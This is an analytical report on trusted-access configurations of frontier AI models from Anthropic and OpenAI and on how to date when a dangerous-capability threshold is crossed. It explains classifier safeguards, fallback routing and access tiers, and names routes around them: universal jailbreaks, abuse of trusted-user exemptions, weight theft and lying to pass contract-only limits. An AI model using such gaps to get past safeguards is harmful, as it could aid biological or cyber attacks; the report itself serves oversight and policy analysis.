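# Trusted-access versions of AI models and the date a danger threshold is crossed

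## Why one model can have several crossing dates

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could help someone do serious harm and so needs stronger protections. Developers and regulators define these thresholds in advance, and the largest developers publish theirs, test new models against them and announce the results. Some of these developers also release one model in several versions. The public gets a version with strict protections against misuse, while users the developer has vetted, such as biologists or security teams, get a version that refuses less in their field. This arrangement is called trusted access. The idea is older than the products. The version history of the safety policy of Anthropic (2026), the US company that develops the Claude models, includes a plan from October 2024 to loosen protections for partners after checking how trustworthy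 they are and how useful their work is. When a model has several versions, any date given for crossing a threshold has to specify the version.

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted individuals and organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes them as "two configurations" of one model with identical weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds to a given text. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 therefore have the same knowledge and skill, and differ only in what Anthropic has put around the weights and in who can use them. In November Anthropic released a successor pair, and its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, again lists one underlying model under two names.

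A configuration is one model together with a particular set of safeguards, tools and permitted users. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm.

### How Fable and Mythos differ

The simplest safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, which builds the refusals into its weights. Fable and Mythos share weights, so they share this training, and Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do. The two differ mostly because of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block or reroute those they judge dangerous. Anthropic writes rules about which content to allow, builds training data from those rules and trains the classifier on that data (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

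When a classifier flags a request on Fable, the request usually goes to a less capable model instead of being refused, which is called fallback. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, biology and chemistry requests currently go to Claude Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Opus has its own classifiers and may block the request again. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Programmers who use Fable through Anthropic's API, the interface for building software on top of the model, get fallback only if they set it up. Otherwise, a flagged request stops.

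When a person asks Fable 5.1 a flagged virology question, Opus 5 answers it. Outside the flagged fields, Fable and Mythos are nearly interchangeable. When Anthropic launched the first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to another model, and that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions.

The flagged fields are broad because much of biology is dual-use, with the same knowledge serving both medicine and weapons. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier cannot reliably distinguish such a project from a malicious one. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and only later allowed everyday medical and classroom questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular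 design still go to Opus.

Besides Fable and Mythos, there is a helpful-only version, which is used inside the company and by selected testers but never by customers. The developer trains it to comply with requests because a refusal during a test hides what the model can do. Much of Anthropic's biological testing of Mythos 5.1 used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which still occasionally refused.

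What the testers look for is uplift: how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available sources, such as textbooks and search engines. Anthropic's expert reviewers score it from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind only a world-leading expert could give. How much uplift is dangerous depends on the threat model, a description of who would do the harm, what help they need and for how long. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic concentrated on attackers who need "persistent guidance" from a model. It named four ways they might get it:

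- developing a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests
- obtaining such a jailbreak from somebody else
- exploiting the exemptions that trusted users enjoy
- stealing the weights

Anthropic thought all four unlikely. It also conceded that its protection was weaker against threats for which a small amount of guidance is enough.

### Three definitions of a threshold

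Two of the thresholds that matter most here come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2, where "CB" stands for "chemical and biological".

CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", and to deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

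To cross the CB-2 threshold, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm. This means a well-resourced team could use the model to take an agent from design to deployment without recruiting one of the small number of world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, catastrophic harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, "a small number" might mean hundreds, and "otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic reworded this threshold on May 26, 2026, so earlier statements about novel weapons refer to different wording.

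OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a comparable level called "High". Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in biology and chemistry if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables "novice" actors to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that the assistance is measured against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

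Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High describe nearly the same person, a near-beginner who wants a known weapon, but only High has a baseline year. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same objection applies to CB-1, since "significantly help" has no number attached either. I think some of the disagreement over any crossing date will come from this wording and would remain even if every version of a model had the same safeguards.

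The second gap, which matters more for dating, is that none of the three definitions mentions safeguards or permitted users. OpenAI's definition refers to what "the model" can do. Anthropic assesses the underlying model and treats safeguards as the response to a crossing, so the threshold stays crossed however good the safeguards are. Its policy refers to "AI systems", though, and a reader could argue that Fable 5.1 with its classifiers running is an AI system that lacks the CB-1 ability.

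### One model, four configurations

The table lists the main configurations of the September model, based on the system card, the help page and Anthropic's release announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*.

| Configuration | Who may use it | What it answers in biology and cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Anthropic staff and selected outside testers | Nearly everything, harmful requests included |
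| Mythos 5.1 for life scientists | Vetted professionals; at launch, a first group of US organizations | Professional life-science research and development; all other safeguards stay on |
| Mythos 5.1 for security teams | Vetted defenders; announced in September, open to applications by November | Security work that Fable would reroute |
| Fable 5.1 | Anyone who signs up | Everyday medicine, biology teaching, finding flaws in source code; life-science research goes to Opus 5, and exploit writing and penetration testing go to Opus 4.8 |

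The name "Mythos 5.1" covers more than one row. Anthropic's testers use it for the model with no safeguards, whereas the Mythos 5.1 that a vetted biologist logs in to has lost only the restrictions on biology. An outsider also cannot be sure that a list like this is complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a passage in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report about the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The biological-weapons classifiers did not run on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and roughly 50,000 people had access.

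### On which day did the model cross?

If the September model has CB-1 capabilities, the date it crossed that threshold depends on whose access counts. The crossing might have happened in the summer, when a snapshot inside the company first had the ability, or when the first vetted biologists logged in. It might not happen until someone who wants a weapon gets hold of one of their accounts. If the public's access is what counts, it may not have happened yet, because Fable hands the dangerous questions to another model. All of these dates assume that the model has the capabilities, and Anthropic is inconsistent about that. In the system card's summary, it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but in the body it calls this "difficult to say with full confidence" and explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as past the threshold.

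The choice of crossing date can decide whether a forecast came true. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* forecast that the company's upcoming models would reach the High level, but did not specify whether an internal model would count. The possible dates can be months apart. Anthropic gave a limited group of cyber defenders its first Mythos-class model in April 2026, and released a model of that class to the public in June, with classifiers around it. Someone who had bet on "Mythos-level hacking ability available by May 1" could have claimed to have won or lost, depending on whether limited access counted. Developers sometimes give the date of their own judgment instead. OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the level above High. The ability behind that judgment must be at least a little older.

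Regulators need a crossing date because legal duties have to start on a specific day. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that a law should cover models once they are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with additional tests of the developer's revenue and spending. Such a law would also need a clause on whether unreleased models count. This already matters in practice because Anthropic also uses CB-1 and CB-2 in its framework for complying with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

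Developers' policies attach different duties to different moments. OpenAI requires strong security controls while a High model is still in development, but it requires safeguards against biological misuse only before external deployment. At Critical, safeguards are due during development whether or not OpenAI plans a release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarizes the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy as a promise to keep at least its current level of protections once a model reaches the chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic's reporting duties have separate triggers. An internal model can trigger a published risk analysis, within 30 days, if it poses much greater risks of sabotage by the AI itself or of automated research. For chemical and biological weapons, the trigger is that Anthropic "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model. The policy leaves open whether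 a release to a few dozen vetted laboratories counts as public deployment. Under a strict reading, Anthropic could have given biologists access to Mythos for months without triggering the reporting duty for these weapons.

Four dates cover the possibilities:

- The existence date is the first day any version of the model, including an internal one, has the threshold capability.
- The trusted-release date is the first day a configuration with that capability is open to anyone outside the developer and its testers.
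- The actor-reach date is the first day someone who fits the threat model can use such a configuration for long enough to matter.
- The general-release date is the first day a configuration with that capability is open to anyone who signs up.

Existence always comes first. Trusted release cannot come later than general release, and the two fall on the same day if the developer skips vetting. Actor reach can fall almost anywhere after existence, because a thief could copy the weights before any release, or an impostor could pass the vetting soon after the program opens. For Mythos 5.1 and CB-1, trusted release had happened by the September announcement, since Anthropic had already enrolled its first life scientists. The existence date is earlier, when a snapshot of the model first had the ability.

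## Listing the configurations open to life scientists

To find a trusted-release date, an analyst first needs a list of every configuration that outsiders could use, because missing one program can put the date months too late. Anthropic and OpenAI have opened at least six life sciences programs since May 2025. Several have similar names, and the companies have published exact start dates for only some of them.

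Most of these programs remove blocks from a model that the public also uses, but OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a separate model built for biology. It may have abilities that no public model has, so it needs its own capability tests.

### Exemptions for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections it had designed for models past a threshold named CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). That threshold closely resembles today's CB-1. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections, but applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out the need.

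The main protection was a classifier whose rules included a middle category of uses that might be legitimate but were also relevant to Anthropic's threat models. A vaccine laboratory could easily have such questions. Anthropic built a verification system for these organizations, and those that already had a relationship with the company and passed its checks could receive "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions". Anthropic kept monitoring them and could switch the classifiers back on if it saw signs of misuse or of work outside the agreed scope. The exemptions covered only classifiers, so the refusals trained into Opus 4 presumably stayed.

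The oldest entry on the list is therefore Opus 4 with some classifier blocks turned off for vetted organizations. Anthropic did not name these organizations or give the day the first one gained access, so May 2025 is the earliest likely date, and outsiders cannot confirm it. Demand was probably low, because the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons and Anthropic expected false alarms to affect a "narrow range of traffic".

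### OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first model the company treated as High in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, and it came with stronger safeguards. The company conceded that its standard safeguards could cause a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers.

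OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a "less restricted version" of the company's services for select institutions. An institution needs a service agreement with OpenAI and applies through its account representative. Once approved, it gets more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization or "other acute risks" and continues to monitor for abuse.

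OpenAI's help page for this program is undated, but it refers to the ChatGPT agent system card, so the program cannot have taken this form before July 2025. OpenAI does not name the models the program covers. If an institution's permission carries over from model to model, each new general model OpenAI releases creates another unblocked configuration the same day, with no announcement.

OpenAI offers a second route to the same kind of access, which organizations apply for through the form *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The form covers one tier, a level of access within a trusted-access program that has its own entry requirements and permissions. This tier lets vetted organizations use OpenAI's "mainline models" for biology. The approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public-health work, genomics, biosecurity and supervised teaching, but each customer may do only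 what it described in its application. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them at its discretion.

OpenAI's form does not specify which blocks the tier removes or when the tier began. Anyone can already use the mainline models, so the tier presumably makes those models answer more requests. The form directs organizations that need the "most bio-capable models" to GPT-Rosalind, so its current wording dates from April 2026 or later, though the tier itself could be older. The tier may be the Special Access Program under a new name. For now an inventory should list both, because the Special Access Program requires an existing service agreement and the newer form does not.

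### GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense

On April 16, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). OpenAI at first limited it to qualified business customers in the United States. They had to be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff on secure systems (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI also checks the applicant's identity (OpenAI's *Request access*). The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. A product lead at OpenAI told reporters that the limits were meant to get the most use from the model while reducing the potential for misuse (Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*).

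OpenAI then widened access in stages. In May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, under which it pays for the use of GPT-Rosalind by developers who build defenses against outbreaks and biological attacks. One of them, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, makes software that screens orders for synthetic DNA so that laboratories do not fill dangerous ones. At the same time, OpenAI opened the model to selected US government and allied partners with public-health or biodefense missions. It named Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which is trying to speed up vaccines against epidemic diseases.

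In early June, eligible organizations worldwide could join the research preview, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Those without a business account could work in a space that OpenAI manages. OpenAI ended the preview stage on September 11 but has kept the eligibility review.

Rosalind Biodefense accepted applicants from any country from the start, so organizations outside the United States could apply for GPT-Rosalind in May, before the worldwide expansion in June.

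The Johns Hopkins laboratory, one of the biodefense partners, intends to build GPT-Rosalind into its own protein-engineering platform. If it does, the platform's users will reach the model through software that OpenAI does not run, and they may have tools that OpenAI's own customers lack. An inventory should list such a platform separately.

In June OpenAI also described a Government Trusted Access pathway for life sciences, limited to defined missions and authorized users, with experts reviewing the scientific output. A footnote in OpenAI's plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from the approved uses. Such research makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and OpenAI takes its definition from a US executive order. The exclusion restricts what customers may do, but OpenAI does not specify whether GPT-Rosalind would refuse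 such a request.

An inventory needs to record whether each use is restricted by a classifier or only by a contract, because a classifier acts on everyone who uses a configuration, including impostors, while a contract restrains only customers who intend to keep it. If a contract is the only barrier to a use, any approved user who is willing to lie can get the model's help with it.

OpenAI's *Rosalind* presents "Rosalind" as a brand, which also covers Rosalind Workbench, a workspace of scientific tools, so the name alone does not show which model someone has. At the April launch, OpenAI released a free plugin that connects its models to more than 50 databases and biology tools, and anyone can use it with the mainline models. A configuration includes its tools, so the mainline model with this plugin is also a new configuration. The general public got access to it on the same day as the first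 vetted customers got GPT-Rosalind.

### GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the scores of the June update of GPT-Rosalind with those of GPT-5.5, a general OpenAI model. The table gives three of the results. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and an answer that uses fewer of them costs less.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind's token use |
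|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Drug chemistry, including potency, toxicity and ways to make a molecule | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% lower |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genomic and other biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% lower |
| LabWorkBench | Troubleshooting and improving real laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% lower |

These leads are small, about one more correct answer in every 42 questions on MedChemBench, one in 83 on GeneBench and one in 14 on LabWorkBench. Some of the lead could come from safeguards. OpenAI does not specify how it ran the comparison, and if it tested GPT-5.5 with the public blocks on, any question the model declined would count against it.

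OpenAI quotes larger numbers on its product page, such as a 53.7% improvement on GeneBench, but that figure is performance per token. The specialized model is about 6% more accurate (21.6 versus 20.4) and uses 31% fewer tokens, which together give roughly the same figure. Most of the advertised improvement therefore comes from using fewer tokens, not from greater ability.

The April results are similar. The first GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, the general model OpenAI chose for comparison, on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a public set of research tasks. OpenAI also tested it with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that supplied unpublished RNA sequences. The model had to predict what a sequence would do and write new ones. Its submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 past human expert scores at predicting and around the 84th at writing. OpenAI counted the best of ten submissions,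 which inflates the model's ranking. It reported no score for a general model on the same task, so the test cannot show how much of the skill came from specialization.

GPT-Rosalind should have its own entry because it is a different model. But its leads over GPT-5.5 are so small that a judgment about GPT-5.5 will usually hold for GPT-Rosalind too, unless GPT-5.5 is already close to the threshold. The gap is widest on laboratory work, which is probably the closest of the three tests to what a novice lacks. But all three measure legitimate research, so none directly measures how much the model would help with a weapon.

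GPT-Rosalind has the clearest launch date, but it cannot mark the first crossing of OpenAI's High level because the company had treated ChatGPT agent as High nine months earlier. The Special Access Program is more likely to be where outsiders first used a High model with fewer blocks, but its start date is unknown. GPT-Rosalind would matter more for the Critical level if a specialized model reached it before a general one.

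### Why Fable blocks so much biology

Until 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and few scientists needed an exemption. With Fable 5, in June, the company extended the blocks to most of biology and chemistry, accepting that they were too broad so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic said it was concerned that well-resourced attackers would use its models for high-risk biological research. It also said the models had become better at real scientific tasks, and gave a test on the shell of a virus as an example.

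The virus was the adeno-associated virus, or AAV, which gene therapies use to carry genes into a patient's cells. Drug developers alter its protein shell to make it a better carrier, but an alteration can stop the shell from assembling. Knowing in advance which alterations will fail saves a lot of laboratory work. Dyno Therapeutics, the company behind OpenAI's RNA test, had unpublished measurements of a set of altered shells, so AI models could not have memorized them. Anthropic had several models predict how each genetic change would affect assembly.

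With their biology blocks turned off, Mythos-class models did better on this task than sophisticated protein language models, which are AI systems built for work on proteins. Anthropic had not trained its general models for the task, and they used biological reasoning alone. An inventory that listed only specialized biology models would therefore miss some of the most capable systems.

Doing well on this test is still far from being able to design a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and the models were judging changes that other people had proposed. To make a virus more dangerous, a designer would have to get much harder properties right, such as how it spreads. The result is relevant to safeguards because the skill is dual-use, and a question about whether an altered shell will assemble reads the same whoever sends it.

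Fable's broad blocks affected the scientists who had the most to gain from the model. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, and 9 of the 14 protein targets in their study produced strong drug candidates. Customers could not do the same work with Fable. Anthropic acknowledged this in August, when it published further results from its Mythos and Opus models and called an access program one of its highest priorities (Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*). Late that month, it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. It kept biologists and chemists on its Opus models, however, even though it had cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% earlier in the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

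### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Alongside Fable 5 in June, Anthropic announced a planned program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry blocks for a small number of researchers and keep the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic described this configuration in one passage as "Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed" and in another as Mythos 5 for selected biology researchers. An analyst who searched only for "Mythos" could miss the first passage, and one who counted names would list the same configuration twice.

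Anthropic expected to admit some researchers within weeks. On August 27, more than two months later, it reported that it had enrolled its first participants and was building the program with the US government. In September, after Mythos 5.1 was released, Anthropic still described open enrollment as coming soon, and IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) listed the program as invite-only. By November, life scientists could apply to the program, which offered Mythos 5.2.

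Based on these announcements, a vetted biologist could first use a Mythos-class model without the biology blocks sometime after the June launch and probably by August 27. The later date is slightly uncertain because access may have started after enrollment. The August group enrolled before Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1. Any participant who started straight away would have used Mythos 5, which would put its trusted release to biologists before that date.

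Several other Anthropic offers to scientists do not belong on the list. The AI for Science program gives researchers credits for using Claude and screens their projects for biosecurity risk, but it does not provide nonpublic models. The discounted subscriptions also leave the safeguards unchanged and only lower the price of an existing configuration.

It is unclear whether life scientists can get Opus 5.5, a model one class below Mythos, with fewer biology blocks. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic reports 82.6% for Opus 5.5 "without safeguards", 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which vetted biologists received in September, and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. The phrase "without safeguards" suggests that Opus 5.5 normally has safeguards that interfere with this kind of work. Anthropic names Opus 5.5 among the models on which security teams can apply for advanced capabilities,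 but for life scientists it mentions "advanced capabilities" without listing models. An inventory should include Opus 5.5 with fewer biology blocks and mark it unconfirmed.

### A checklist for each configuration

The list would need the same entries for programs at Google DeepMind or any other developer. A date for the whole field, such as the first day any vetted outsider could use a model with CB-1 capabilities, depends on every developer near the threshold.

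If a developer has not published an entry, it is best recorded as "not published", with whatever range of dates the evidence allows, such as "July 2025 or later" for the Special Access Program. The right-hand column fills in the checklist for Anthropic's current configuration for life scientists, mostly from its November product page.

| What to record | Mythos 5.2 for life scientists |
|---|---|
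| Exact model and version | Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 |
| Blocks removed from a public model, or a separate model | Blocks removed |
| What the user gains | Advanced biology capabilities |
| What stays blocked | Cybersecurity requests, under the June plan; not itemized for version 5.2 |
| How each remaining limit works: training, classifier or contract | Not itemized |
| Tools that come with the model | Not itemized; Anthropic's June protein-design work used specialist software |
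| Who is eligible | Vetted life scientists, who apply through the verification program |
| First day an outsider could use it, and the evidence | November 2026 for this version; the program enrolled its first participants by August 27 |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring |
| Capability tests on this configuration | 85.1% on the protein-binder test; 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 74.6% for Fable 5.2 |
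| Other names for the same configuration | In June, Anthropic also described the equivalent version of Mythos 5 as Fable 5 without biology and chemistry safeguards |
| Date of the page consulted | December 2026 |

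## Listing the configurations open to security teams, companies and governments

Cybersecurity programs are harder to list than the life sciences ones because they have more levels and change faster. OpenAI released four cybersecurity models between April and November 2026, and a given access level now unlocks only some of its models.

The programs exist because defenders do much of what attackers do. A security team looks for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an intruder could use. It often also writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the flaw is real and the repair works. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the code or from someone planning a break-in.

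### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work. Ordinary users of that model faced trained refusals and classifiers meant to detect suspicious activity, and OpenAI expected both to interrupt some legitimate security work. The program reduced these interruptions for vetted people and teams, who were still barred from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission. Teams that needed "even more cyber capable or permissive models" could ask to join a separate, invite-only program. OpenAI did not name those models, so the first entry on the list is an unnamed configuration from February 2026 or later.

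In April OpenAI added access tiers and offered a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to users who passed the strictest checks. It planned to start with a limited group and expand over time to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

By May 7 the program had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

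- GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards, for general use
- GPT-5.5 with trusted access, for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analyzing malware
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialized work such as penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points

OpenAI published two pairs of sample answers to show how the levels differ. The first request was for a working exploit for a publicly known vulnerability in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Default GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat as a possible security risk or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner that detects the vulnerable version. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote a small vulnerable server and a working exploit for it.

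The second request was to run that exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to check whether the user's own systems were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tool and reported breaking into a local test service with it. In these examples, the middle level allows demonstrating an attack in a test setup but not carrying one out on a running system. OpenAI chose the examples, and two requests are too few to show how consistently each level keeps to its limit.

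OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. A capability judgment about GPT-5.5 should therefore roughly hold for GPT-5.5-Cyber too, though users can access more of that capability in GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI gave a preview to defenders of critical infrastructure in May and released the full version on June 22 (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026).

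### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced frequent refusals. That month OpenAI reorganized its access levels into two tiers called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models without the system-level guardrails that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, beginning with GPT-5.5-Cyber and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

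OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each configuration completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits into one attack.

| Configuration | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with default safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
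| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the guardrails raised the rate by only half a percentage point. The refusals on these requests must come almost entirely from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, and OpenAI had to train a different model to remove them. With Fable and Mythos, classifiers account for most of the difference. An impostor with Blue access would gain very little on these requests. Blue probably matters more for routine defensive work, which the test leaves out. The test also measures only whether a model responds, not whether its exploit works.

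The last two rows both belong to the "Daybreak Red" tier, so the tier name alone doesn't identify a configuration. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and reads the browser's stored login data. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

A general model can outperform a specialized one. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models on every task. But according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did better at finding and writing up vulnerabilities, and on one exploit-writing test under its standard limit on the number of steps. As in biology, an analyst should check the general model as well.

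### The levels for GPT-6 and later

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. The public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. A small group of testers got the stronger cyber access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it through Daybreak (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). For the Critical level, the day those testers first got access is a better starting point for the trusted-release date than the launch of any model with "Cyber" in its name.

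GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. OpenAI reported that the model outperformed Astra on most security tasks and that researchers had used it to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, that was more than five times the number in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber needs its own capability assessment.

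By late November OpenAI listed the following permissions for each model.

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
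| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Organizations with separate approval |

Blue approval therefore has no effect on OpenAI's newest general models. A Blue user who wants fewer refusals has to choose an older or smaller model, and individuals cannot apply for Red.

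Earlier in November, OpenAI gave all Blue users standard safeguards on Astra. By the end of the month it had made an exception for those whose organization also had Red approval, which an inventory a few weeks old would miss.

Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak. In OpenAI's Codex app, each user then has to turn it on, since it is off by default. One approved person can therefore use two configurations of the same model on the same day.

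OpenAI is adding a group within Red for defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Shao reported that Google's Fairwind program offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave access to a list of partners instead of taking open applications. In early April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organizations used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems. Each had to meet Anthropic's security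 requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The June partners did not all start on June 2, the date of the announcement, because security checks came before access. The April group gives a clearer date, so the trusted-release date for Mythos-class hacking ability is early April 2026, unless an outside organization had earlier access that Anthropic has not disclosed.

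### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Any security team could also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. At first, the program had one level and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic updated the program's rules to create three tiers and include Mythos. The first section's table gives this date less exactly, as "by November." Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the terms.

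| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank-transfer networks; research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | Up to 25 |

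Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. Operating a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access.

Every Anthropic tier includes Mythos, and the tiers differ only in how far Anthropic loosens the cyber safeguards. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use the same Mythos 5.2 as a power-grid testing team, but the safeguards block more of the work. At OpenAI, a higher tier can also give access to a different model.

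Some activities remain prohibited in all three tiers:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

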